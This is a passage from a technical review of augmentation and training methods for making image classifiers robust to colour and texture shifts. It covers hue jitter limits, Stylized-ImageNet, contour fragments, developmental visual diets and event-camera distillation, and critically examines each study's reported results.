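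They also tried replacing the skin only in melanoma images. The training set had 6,224 images without melanoma and 774 with it, so they added altered copies to bring the melanoma class up to 6,224. The resulting network scored 99.2% on its training images and 79.5% on test images. This was the largest gap among the four networks they compared, and they attribute it to overfitting to the synthetic backgrounds. That explanation is plausible, because only melanoma images had synthetic backgrounds in training, and the network could lower its loss by learning this. But each melanoma appeared about eight times, so the network may have memorised the lesions instead.

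| Training images | Accuracy on the usual test images | Accuracy on real images of dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| All, unaltered | 0.743 | 0.820 |
| All, plus melanomas with new skin | 0.795 | 0.630 |
| Equal classes, unaltered | 0.848 | 0.640 |
| Equal classes, both with new skin | 0.836 | 0.660 |

The one-sided augmentation improved accuracy on the usual test images but reduced it from 0.820 to 0.630 on 100 real images of dark skin. The background swaps may not be the main cause of that drop, because the network trained on equal numbers of unaltered images scored only 0.640.

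The last two rows are a fairer test of the method, and they differ by only two images out of 100. Replacing the skin in both classes made the network more robust to synthetic changes of skin tone, but there is no good evidence that it helped with real patients. Random backgrounds that did not look like skin worked about as well as the six skin tones on the synthetic test (0.816 compared with 0.810). A flat colour worked badly, with an accuracy of 0.564 when guessing would give 0.5. The important factors seem to be a varied background with some texture and the same treatment for both classes.

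### Choosing the strength

The shifts that a camera or scanner is likely to produce should determine the augmentation. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each.

| Expected shift | Augmentation to try first |
|---|---|
| White-balance errors or different lamps | Planckian jitter, or small separate changes to the three channels |
| A camera that switches to infrared at night | Random greyscale, with jitter of brightness and contrast |
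| Repainted vehicles or clothes in new colours | Wide hue jitter |
| A new scanner or staining procedure | Colour jitter or Colorist |

Greyscale is only a rough substitute for infrared, in which a dark jacket can look light, so the training set should include some real night images if they are available.

For hue jitter, the distance between classes sets an upper limit. Suppose the typical hues of two classes are Δ degrees apart, each class varies by up to s degrees around its own hue, and jitter adds up to θ degrees in either direction. Their hues stay separate as long as

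2(s + θ) < Δ.

If ripe fruit has a hue of 30°, unripe fruit has a hue of 70° and each varies by 10° in either direction, the hue shift θ has to stay below 10°. In PyTorch, where a hue setting of 0.5 means half the colour circle, the setting has to be less than 0.03. Wider jitter makes some ripe fruit look unripe while keeping the label "ripe".

Colour jitter discards less useful information when the classes already overlap in hue. Lengyel and colleagues gave the ten digits typical hues spaced 36° apart and varied how far individual images strayed from them. Jitter lowered accuracy when the colours were consistent and raised it when they varied widely. A network that pooled over hues outperformed one that kept them separate once the standard deviation of each digit's hue reached 48°, more than the spacing between neighbouring hues.

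How much hue jitter a network needs depends on its structure. On flowers, Lengyel and colleagues found that their equivariant network didn't benefit from raising the hue setting above 0.2, or 72° in either direction. This makes sense because the network has three built-in hue rotations, and no hue is more than 60° from the nearest one. An ordinary network has none, so its jitter has to cover the whole range of expected hues.

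An engineer can train networks with several strengths of hue jitter and test each one on validation images whose colours are shifted in small steps across the expected range. The best choice is usually the weakest setting that keeps accuracy steady across that range without a large loss in any class that depends on colour. If no setting does both, the colour-dependent classes may need a separate model trained without hue jitter, or the camera may need better colour calibration.

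## Training that keeps contours and disrupts texture

Colour augmentation barely changes textures such as the weave of a jacket or the fur of a cat. To make a network rely less on texture, engineers can disrupt textures in the training images while keeping the outlines. They have tried repainting photographs, reducing them to lines, and starting training with blurred, low-contrast pictures. A few researchers change the network instead.

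### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet in 2018 by repainting each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, while keeping the original labels. One lemur may appear in thick oil strokes and the next in pale watercolour, so texture is of little use for predicting the class, but most of the outline remains.

The style transfer behind their cue-conflict images was too slow for more than a million photographs, so they used adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which takes a single pass:

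1. An encoder network turns the photograph and the painting into filter responses.
2. The program shifts and rescales each filter's responses to the photograph until their mean and standard deviation match those for the painting.
3. A decoder network turns the result back into an image.

AdaIN changes how strong a filter's responses are on average but not where in the image they are strongest, so objects keep their places. Switching to AdaIN also meant that a network couldn't score well on the cue-conflict test just by getting used to AdaIN's quirks, because the test still used images from the slow method. Colorist does the same calculation as AdaIN, but on red, green and blue values instead of filter responses.

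Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNet on the new images to check that the repainting had removed local cues. BagNet uses only small patches, so it should fail if the patches no longer contain useful texture. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent for networks trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33×33 patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
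| BagNet, 17×17 patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9×9 patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Almost nothing useful was left in the smallest patches, but 33×33 patches still gave 48.9% accuracy, about a hundred times that of guessing. A patch of that size can hold a fair amount of contour, such as an ear or part of a wheel, so the repainting probably removed texture much more thoroughly than local shape.

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The next table shows how four ResNet-50s did on ordinary photographs. The last column is a score for object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

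| Training images | ImageNet top-1 (%) | ImageNet top-5 (%) | Object detection (mAP50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13 | 92.86 | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 60.18 | 82.62 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.59 | 92.14 | 74.0 |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ordinary | 76.72 | 93.28 | 75.1 |

The shape bias of 81% comes from the network trained only on stylised images, which lost 16 points of top-1 accuracy. The 76.72% comes from a different network, whose training ended with 60 epochs on ordinary photographs. Those epochs may well have restored some of its preference for texture, so it would be a mistake to quote the two figures together.

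The gain from 76.13% to 76.72% is also hard to attribute to the stylised images. All the networks that used them started from weights already trained on ImageNet, and the most accurate one was then trained for 45 epochs on both datasets and 60 more on ImageNet alone. No network in the comparison was trained for the same extra time on ordinary photographs alone. The 82.62% top-5 accuracy after stylised training doesn't show that stylised images alone can teach a network to recognise photographs, because that network had already learned from photographs.

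Object detection improved only when training included both kinds of image. The network with the 81% shape bias scored 70.6, no better than the ordinary one. It should have improved too if, as Geirhos and colleagues suggested, a preference for shape helps detection because the boxes follow the outlines of objects.

These figures are now mostly history, but researchers still use the stylised network as a standard of comparison for newer methods.

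### Where stylised training costs accuracy

*Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (Brochu, 2019) repeated the procedure on four smaller datasets with networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-34 on ordinary test images. The figures for dog breeds and food are top-5 accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary images | Stylised images | Both |
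|---|---|---|---|
| Dice with 4 to 20 faces (6 classes) | 99.94 | 99.76 | 99.97 |
| Cats and dogs (2 classes) | 99.15 | 97.77 | 99.07 |
| Dog breeds (120 classes) | 94.58 | 85.54 | 92.63 |
| Food (101 classes) | 92.90 | 77.00 | 89.73 |

Stylised training barely reduced performance on dice, which differ in shape, but reduced it a great deal on food. The food dataset includes five kinds of soup, and bowls of soup have similar outlines whatever the kind. Repainting a photograph of soup can therefore remove the only evidence for its label, just as strong hue jitter can make a ripe fruit look unripe. Mixing ordinary images into the training data recovered most of the loss.

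Mixed training made the networks far better at recognising stylised images. On stylised food, top-5 accuracy rose from 18.16% to 73.31%. The network had trained on the same kind of image, so this gain is little evidence about how it would handle other texture shifts.

Brochu also tried domain-adversarial training, which adds a second output that classifies each image as ordinary or stylised. During training, the program reverses the sign of the error signal from this output before it reaches the shared layers. The shared layers therefore learn features that make the two kinds of image harder to tell apart. These should be features common to both versions of a picture, such as contours. Brochu reports that the method raised robustness and shape bias but not accuracy.

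### Random style transfer for vision transformers

Each photograph has only one repainted copy in Stylized-ImageNet. Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, proposed StyleAug, which restyles the images during training, so that a photograph looks different each time the network receives it. StyleAug also uses AdaIN, but it takes the style from another photograph in the same training batch rather than from a painting. It then blends the result with the original:

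x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·x_styled,

where x is the original image and m is a random number, usually between 0.4 and 0.6. The blend keeps about half of the original appearance, which makes it less likely that the label stops fitting the image.

The full method shows the network the original and two restyled copies, and adds a penalty when its predictions differ:

loss = L + 12·JSD,
JSD = (1/3) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ M).

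L is the usual loss on the original, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three predictions, and M is their average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the network is choosing between "cat" and "dog", and gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on one copy and 0.3 on the other. The average is 0.7 and the JSD is 0.19, so the penalty comes to 2.29, while the usual loss is only 0.11. Training will therefore do much more to move the third prediction closer to the other two than to make the first one more confident.

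Umakantha and colleagues trained a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet with several augmentations. StyleAug gave both models their highest shape bias. With the consistency penalty, it also gave the transformer its best accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images. RandAugment, which applies a random series of standard image changes, came close on ordinary images. The ResNet-50 was more accurate with either RandAugment or AugMix than with StyleAug. The choice of augmentation therefore depends on the architecture, so a result from a convolutional network may not carry over to the transformer inside a multimodal model.

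The consistency penalty raised the transformer's accuracy with every augmentation, but some of the gain may come from extra training. With the penalty, the network processed three versions of each image and, because the batch size was 150 instead of 400, made more than twice as many weight updates per epoch. This doesn't affect the comparison between StyleAug and other augmentations that used the same penalty. But StyleAug changes colours as well as textures, so its effect on shape bias can't be attributed to the texture changes alone.

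### Whole contours and broken contours

An edge map removes texture and colour and leaves only lines. When Hermann and colleagues turned half of their training images into edge maps, shape bias rose by only about five points, even though edge maps might seem the most direct way to teach shape. Experiments with broken outlines suggest why the gain was so small.

People can recognise a bicycle behind railings even when they see only strips of it. Joining such pieces into one shape is called contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested it in 50 people and more than 1,000 models, using pictures of 12 kinds of everyday object, such as trucks, bananas and sewing machines.

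The researchers made the pictures with filters that measure the strength and direction of the edge at each point. They drew complete contours from these measurements, then replaced the contours with separate marks. Some pictures used short line segments that followed the direction of the contour, and others used round dots, called phosphenes, which have no direction. The number of marks ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum that would fit without overlapping.

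People and most models did very well on complete contours but differed greatly on fragmented ones. Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's accuracy. With the full number of marks, the curves give about 83% for people and 15% for models that answered with their usual ImageNet labels, where guessing would give 8%. Fitting a new linear classifier to each model's internal features, using 120 fragmented images, raised the models' figure to about 44%. The features therefore contained more information about the objects than the usual labels revealed, but much less than people can use.

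Lonnqvist and colleagues then tried to teach the skill. They trained ResNet-18s on different combinations of images:

- ordinary ImageNet photographs
- complete contours alone
- photographs together with complete contours
- photographs together with line segments, dots or both

Training on contours alone had almost no effect on shape bias, and adding complete contours to the photographs had less effect than adding fragments. The networks trained on photographs and fragments had a higher shape bias than the Stylized-ImageNet ResNet-50, whether the fragments were segments, dots or both.

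Complete contours have distinctive local pieces, so a network can identify a cup by the curve of its handle without relating the handle to the rim. This would be use of local shape in Burgert and colleagues' sense. If the contour is broken into dots, each dot looks the same in every class, and only their arrangement distinguishes a cup from a boot. The network therefore has to join fragmented contours, whereas it only has to detect complete ones.

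Training on dots also raised shape bias, which complicates this account a little. Lonnqvist and colleagues measure contour integration by "integration bias", a model's accuracy on segments minus its accuracy on dots. The idea is that a segment's direction, which a dot lacks, helps a viewer join the pieces. Having to combine marks over a large area may be enough to raise shape bias, whether or not the network follows a line from one mark to the next.

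The comparison with Stylized-ImageNet calls for caution because it is between a ResNet-18 and a larger ResNet-50. It also measures shape bias by accuracy on cue-conflict images rather than by the usual ratio, so the result can't be compared with the 81%. The networks trained with fragments also became slightly worse at recognising full-colour pictures. The comparison between fragments and complete contours is sounder because those networks shared an architecture and a training procedure.

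Large training sets may teach contour integration without any special images. Across 1,038 models, accuracy on the fragments correlated with training set size at 0.81, and architecture mattered little by comparison. GPT-4o, a multimodal model that OpenAI released in 2024, did almost as well as people without practice. Lonnqvist and colleagues also report that models with a larger integration bias were more accurate on corrupted images, with a correlation of 0.67 across 50 models. The correlation was equally strong for ordinary ImageNet images, so the result may only reflect that better models do better on most tasks.

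### Spacing out the pooling

Training on new images takes a lot of computing. Sawada and colleagues proposed dilated pooling, which avoids most of it because only the final classification layer needs retraining. A 3×3 max-pooling window normally keeps the largest of nine adjacent responses. With a dilation of 2, the nine responses have gaps between them and are spread over a 5×5 area.

The researchers tested this on six small datasets with a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. They also tested a network that had instead been trained on ImageNet with spaced-out convolutional filters (a dilation of 3). The table gives accuracy in percent, and the "smoothness score" is explained below it.

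| Dataset | Smoothness score | Standard network | Dilated pooling | Dilated filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6 | 42.9 | 46.8 |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5 | 58.7 | 45.0 |

Dilated pooling helped on silhouettes and traffic signs but hurt on the other four datasets, including sketches. Dilated filters beat the standard network on five of the six datasets but lost 26.5 points on dog breeds, where coat and markings matter. The standard network had trained on ImageNet, the source of the dog photographs, so both methods' losses on dog breeds may come partly from disturbing filters that already suited those pictures.

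Sawada and colleagues propose a score for deciding in advance whether a dataset needs a network that favours shape. They smooth each image with a method that removes small changes in brightness and keeps strong edges, then measure how similar the smoothed image is to the original. A sketch hardly changes, so it scores close to 1, while a photograph of fur changes a lot and scores lower. They recommend dilated pooling when the average score is above 0.8.

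The score is a sensible description of a dataset, but the rule doesn't work well on the datasets that suggested it. Four of the six datasets score above 0.8, but dilated pooling lowered accuracy on two of those four. The study also has no cue-conflict or suppression test, so the claim that dilated pooling makes a network favour shape rests only on which datasets showed better accuracy. An engineer with a few hundred drawings and little computing power could try dilated pooling in an afternoon, but it isn't a general remedy for texture shifts.

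### Starting with blurred images

Blur removes fine texture and leaves large shapes. Newborn babies have blurry vision that sharpens as they grow, and some researchers have copied this order by training models on blurred images before sharp ones. Others have similarly started with greyscale images before moving to colour.

Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, start training with heavily blurred images and halve the blur in steps. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the network trains for 13 epochs with a two-pixel blur, 27 with a one-pixel blur and 160 with mostly sharp images. They found that a network quickly lost its ability to recognise blurred images once it moved on to sharp ones, so they kept some of the earlier blur in every later stage, in proportion to the time already spent on it. In the last stage,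 6.5% of the images have the heavy blur, 13.5% have the light blur and 80% are sharp.

The method reduced the average error on 15 common corruptions by up to 8.30% on CIFAR-10 and 4.43% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, with a small loss of clean accuracy. The test corruptions included other kinds of blur but not the Gaussian blur used in training. Because a fifth of the images stay blurred until the end of training, the method is partly an ordinary blur augmentation.

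### The developmental visual diet

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitate more of human development. They collected measurements of how eyesight changes from birth to age 25 and used them to alter sharpness, contrast and colour throughout training. Each epoch corresponds to an age of t months, and every training image passes through three steps.

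**Sharpness.** The program blurs the image with a Gaussian filter of width

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100·x),

where w is the width of the image in pixels and x is visual acuity. An acuity of 20/600 means that a person has to stand 20 feet away to see what a normal adult sees from 600. For an image 224 pixels wide, this gives a blur of about 9 pixels. At normal adult acuity, x is 1 and the blur is only 0.3 pixels.

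**Contrast.** The program splits the image into waves of different widths and directions with a Fourier transform. It removes every wave whose power is below the threshold

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

and puts the rest back together. P_max is the power of the strongest wave, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, which rises from about 0 to 1. With β = 0.0001, a newborn's image loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest. The threshold falls as C rises, and once t exceeds λ it falls faster still.

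**Colour.** The program mixes the image with its greyscale copy:

I = (1 − S) · I_grey + S · I_colour,

where S is colour sensitivity at that age. When S is 0.5, the strawberry pixel (220, 40, 40) becomes (157, 67, 67), a dull red.

The speed of development is also adjustable. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of speed, β and λ on mini-ecoset, a dataset of 280,000 images, and chose three. They then used those three on ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. The table gives the settings and the shape bias of a ResNet-50 on each dataset. Adults have a shape bias of about 0.96.

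| Training | Months per epoch | β | λ | Shape bias, mini-ecoset | Shape bias, ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | – | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| DVD-P, favours accuracy | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| DVD-B, balanced | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DVD-S, favours shape | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The network takes all 300 epochs of training to reach the age of 25 at one month per epoch, and 75 epochs at four months per epoch. Clean accuracy on ecoset was 62.99% with ordinary training and 65.03% with DVD-P, while DVD-B was 4.3 points below ordinary training. A mild diet can therefore raise both shape bias and clean accuracy, but a stronger one raises shape bias and lowers clean accuracy.

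Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly by the shape bias they produced on mini-ecoset, so the mini-ecoset scores may be inflated. The ecoset scores are more convincing because they come from the same settings. DVD-B also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers, and in networks trained without labels. Most of these scores come from one trained copy of each network. They are also medians over categories, so they are only roughly comparable with the 81% for Stylized-ImageNet.

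Lu and colleagues trained networks with the changes to contrast, sharpness and colour, alone and in combination. In this experiment, all three together gave a shape bias of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for contrast alone, 0.41 for sharpness alone and 0.44 for sharpness with colour. They say at one point that contrast alone matched all three together, but these figures suggest otherwise. Contrast was still by far the largest factor, which is surprising given how much earlier work concentrated on blur.

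Their explanation is that blur removes fine detail, whether strong or weak, while the contrast step removes weak detail, whether coarse or fine. In a photograph, the strongest waves mostly carry the layout of large objects and the weak ones surface pattern. Blurring keeps a faint pattern of broad folds on a curtain, but the contrast step removes it. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than sharpness, so the network trains for longer without weak detail.

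Lu and colleagues tested whether the order of the diet matters by shuffling the levels of sharpness, contrast and colour over time. After the first 20 months of simulated age, the network trained in the normal order kept a clearly higher shape bias than the shuffled one, on average over three training runs. This suggests that the order adds to the benefit of the augmentations themselves, though the experiment doesn't show which of the three factors depends on it.

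The shape bias appeared by about the tenth epoch of DVD-B and remained as the images became clearer. The results were similar when the researchers removed Gaussian blur from the standard augmentations that every network in the study received, and when they replaced the sharp contrast threshold with a gradual one.

**Corrupted images.** Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 corruptions at five levels of severity. At the high levels, it was about twice as accurate as an ordinarily trained network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under image-quality problems such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Some of these tests resemble the training, since Gaussian blur is one of the three training steps and JPEG compression discards weak frequency components, much as the contrast step does. The gains under noise and rain are better evidence that the benefit extends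 to conditions absent from training. The contrast step alone helped with most corruptions, while the sharpness and colour steps helped mainly with blur and JPEG compression.

DVD-B also resisted adversarial attacks better than ordinary training. One test used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes the image in many small steps. At the strongest setting, accuracy was 39% with DVD-B and 11% with ordinary training. Even that setting was weak, since it changed each colour value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. Networks with adversarial training did better against these attacks and on JPEG compression, but DVD-B matched or beat them on most other corruptions and needed less than a quarter of the computing time.

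**Hidden shapes.** A network may score well on cue-conflict images without being able to recognise an overall shape. Lu and colleagues therefore used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 scenes whose parts form a hidden object, such as a village whose houses and streets make up a teapot. They counted how often each network named the hidden shape. All the networks in the table except the large vision transformer are ResNet-50s.

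| Network | Named the hidden shape (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.71 |
| Stylised training | 14.32 |
| DVD-P | 16.43 |
| Large vision transformer | 17.13 |
| DVD-S | 36.21 |

The stylised network did little better than the ordinary one here, despite its high shape bias, and its internal representation grouped the pictures by scene rather than by hidden shape. DVD-S did much better, although it still missed the shape in nearly two thirds of the pictures. DVD-P, which kept its clean accuracy, was only about two points ahead of the stylised network, so choosing it for its accuracy means accepting weaker recognition of overall shapes than with DVD-S.

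## Checking whether the training helped and what it cost

A higher shape bias is useful only if the network also makes fewer mistakes on the images it will receive. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether increasing shape bias reduces those mistakes. An engineer can avoid much of that dispute by measuring accuracy on each expected shift directly, but must still weigh any gain against the accuracy lost on ordinary images.

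### The case for shape

Geirhos and colleagues argued that noise, rain and snow easily spoil a texture but leave an object's outline fairly stable, so a network that uses shape should cope better with poor images. They took the ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, their set of repainted photographs, and tested it on images with noise, altered contrast, filtered detail and local warping. It beat an ordinary ResNet-50 on almost all of these distortions and came close to human robustness, although it had not been trained on any of them. This was striking because earlier work had found that training on one distortion generally doesn't help with others.

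The exception was blurring (low-pass filtering), where the stylised network did worse than the ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this was because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

They also report results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 common corruptions to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths. Training on ordinary and stylised images together reduced the corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Performance improved strongly on 13 of the 15 corruptions, including defocus and motion blur, so adding ordinary photographs seems to have removed much of the weakness to blur.

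Stylised training makes texture less useful for predicting the label, and it also shows the network a much wider variety of images. Either change could explain the robustness.

### Separating shape from style

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, tried to tell the two explanations apart. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes with several kinds of image:

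- **Edge maps** keep the contours but have no texture or painting style.
- **Stylised edge maps** add the style of a painting to the contours, still without the texture of the photograph.
- **Blended images** average a stylised edge map with the original photograph, which brings the natural texture back.

Each of these networks trained on its special images for 75 epochs, then on those images and ordinary photographs for another 75. All the networks reached about 87% clean accuracy, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results. The table shows the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images and the average accuracy on 15 common corruptions.

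| Special training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Blended images | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Adding painting styles to the edge maps raised that accuracy by almost ten points. Training on the blended images produced the most robust network, although it gave fewer shape answers than networks given any other special training. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes from the variety of styles and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product.

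Their ranking of the networks by shape bias depends on counting shape answers. By the usual ratio, the network trained on stylised photographs has a shape bias of 34/36, or 94%, and the edge-map network has 46/61, or 75%. Their conclusion also holds with this ratio, because the blended-image network is the most robust but has a ratio of 63%, lower than that of the edge-map network, which is the least robust.

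Two further controls support the explanation based on variety. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings, so the styles don't need to be unusual. When the researchers varied the proportions of the blend, robustness fell if the images were almost entirely photograph or almost entirely stylised edge map. The best training images seem to look varied but still resemble photographs.

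The pattern was similar in ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, and in a test with 200 classes. In that larger test, pretraining on edge maps before stylised photographs led to 337 shape answers out of 880, compared with 273 for stylised photographs alone. But it lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

Mummadi and colleagues also adapted the ordinary network to each corruption by retraining only the numbers that rescale and shift its normalised responses, leaving the filters unchanged. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% under Gaussian blur and from 61.3% to 82.7% under speckle noise. Because the network trained on the same corruption it was tested on, this isn't a fair test of robustness. It does suggest that ordinary training had already produced useful filters but given them too little weight.

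The study shows that a higher shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust, although using shape could still help. Noise adds false edges and blur weakens real ones, so a network trained on clean edge maps may be unusually fragile. It may also recognise short pieces of contour instead of whole outlines, as Lonnqvist and colleagues' experiments with broken contours suggest. A proponent of global shape could therefore reasonably argue that training on edge maps didn't test its benefits.

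### Later studies of the same question

Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, then tested it on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets changed the style, for example to sketches or silhouettes, and 12 added noise, blur or other degradation. As shape bias rose, robustness to style changes usually rose and robustness to degradation fell.

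They drew this conclusion from curves fitted to the results, so it describes a trend that individual networks may not follow. Part of the trend is built in, because one of the five style sets consists of the same cue-conflict images they used to calculate shape bias. No such overlap explains the fall in robustness to noise. This fall seems to contradict Geirhos and colleagues, whose network trained on stylised images resisted noise well, but the two findings are compatible if robustness depends on how the training raised the shape bias.

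Darkening the image, distorting it on a grid and moving it sideways were the augmentations that helped most on average. None of these is an obvious way to teach shape. Another distortion, which makes the image wavy, left the network 3.5 points worse than no augmentation.

Golpayegani and colleagues also argue that a model can become more robust without losing accuracy on clean images. With grid distortion, accuracy rose from 89.06% to 94.92% on clean images and from an average of 38.85% to 42.98% on the altered sets. But every clean-image accuracy in their table is a multiple of 1/256, and their batch size was 256, so the figures may come from a single batch. In that case, the gain on clean images is 15 photographs. The augmented training sets were also twice as large as the original, so longer training may explain some of the improvement.

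*Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) tested networks on images from new domains and found that accuracy first rose with shape bias and then fell. The best level of shape bias differed between domains. This was an early result on convolutional networks, but it fits the later evidence that no single level is best.

Gavrikov and Keuper also warn against mixing different kinds of training in one correlation. Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the others, and resistance to adversarial attacks had little connection with most other kinds of robustness. Some correlations from earlier studies disappeared once every network had the same architecture. A rule derived from a few adversarially trained networks may therefore fail for a network trained with colour jitter.

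### Learning from an event camera

In *The Shape of Events* (September 2026), Kihara, Yasuki and Taki tested a new way to teach contours, using data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full pictures. When the camera or the object moves, edges produce a strong signal, while a uniform wall produces none. Kihara and colleagues expected a network trained on such data to depend on edges rather than colour, and they tried to transfer this reliance on edges to a network for ordinary photographs.

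They used knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's probabilities:

1. The teacher is a ResNet-34 trained on event recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. It classifies 48.43% of the recordings correctly.
2. For each training example, the student processes the photograph and the teacher processes the recording of the same photograph.
3. The program divides both networks' class scores by a temperature T = 3 before converting them to probabilities. If two classes have scores of 6 and 3, the probabilities change from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.73 and 0.27, so the student learns more about which classes the teacher finds similar.
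4. The student minimises a loss that combines the correct labels with the teacher's probabilities.

The loss is

L = (1 − α) · L_labels + α · T² · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student),

with α = 0.2 for the main student. L_labels is the usual classification loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. After training, the student needs only ordinary photographs.

Kihara and colleagues compared nine ResNet-34s on ImageNet's validation images in colour and in greyscale. The accuracies below are percentages, and the relative accuracy is for greyscale.

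| Training | Clean | Greyscale | Relative accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.90 | 62.45 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Labels and event teacher | 69.70 | 64.64 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Event teacher only | 53.50 | 52.58 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Labels and colour teacher | 74.72 | 62.97 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Labels and greyscale teacher | 74.60 | 69.51 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Labels and black-and-white teacher | 64.81 | 56.20 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
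| Adversarial | 66.02 | 49.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Added noise | 74.35 | 63.32 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 72.18 | 62.53 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

The main event-distilled student gained 2.19 points of accuracy in greyscale and lost 4.20 points in colour. The network that learned only from the event teacher has the highest relative accuracy in the table, mainly because it is so inaccurate in colour. Its greyscale accuracy is almost ten points below that of the ordinary network.

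Shape bias predicts these results poorly. The adversarially trained network has the highest shape bias and the lowest greyscale accuracy. Kihara and colleagues suggest that adversarial training discourages the use of fine texture and may leave the network more dependent on colour. Stylised training doubled the shape bias but barely changed greyscale accuracy.

The adversarially trained network also did worse than the ordinary one on sketches and edge drawings, but *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarially trained networks did better on stylised images and silhouettes. The network in the 2026 study trained against a fairly strong attack and for only 50 epochs, compared with 120 for the others, so it may not show how well the method can work.

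The event-distilled student averaged 65.4% accuracy over ten hue rotations, including the unrotated images, compared with 61.8% for the ordinary network. It also did better on sketches (28.1% compared with 23.7%). On ImageNet-C, it did better under JPEG compression and fog, about the same or worse under noise, and sometimes worse under heavy blur. When the researchers confined the noise to the finest detail, the student lost 12.2 points and the ordinary network lost 29.6. Ordinary noise may have remained a problem because it also affects coarser detail, which holds most of the edge information.

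The greyscale teacher is a simpler alternative, and it did better on both kinds of image in the table. The fairest comparison is with the colour teacher, because the two students had the same training settings. Switching from the colour teacher to the greyscale one lowered the score on colour images by 0.12 points and raised it on greyscale images by 6.54 points.

Kihara and colleagues say that their event-distilled student was the only network to improve on all four main measures: hue rotation, sketches, very fine noise and transfer to other datasets. They compared six networks but did not include the student of the greyscale teacher. A network may still learn something from an event camera that it can't learn from greyscale photographs, but a camera operator worried about losing colour at night has little reason to start with an event camera.

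Another control, which used edge maps as the teacher's input, gives some support to Mummadi and colleagues' finding, this time on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its student had a shape bias of 0.27, almost the same as the 0.26 of the network trained with added noise. But under very fine noise, the edge-map student scored 35.6% and the noise-trained network scored 58.2%. The ordinary network had a lower shape bias than either, but scored 44.3%, higher than the edge-map student.

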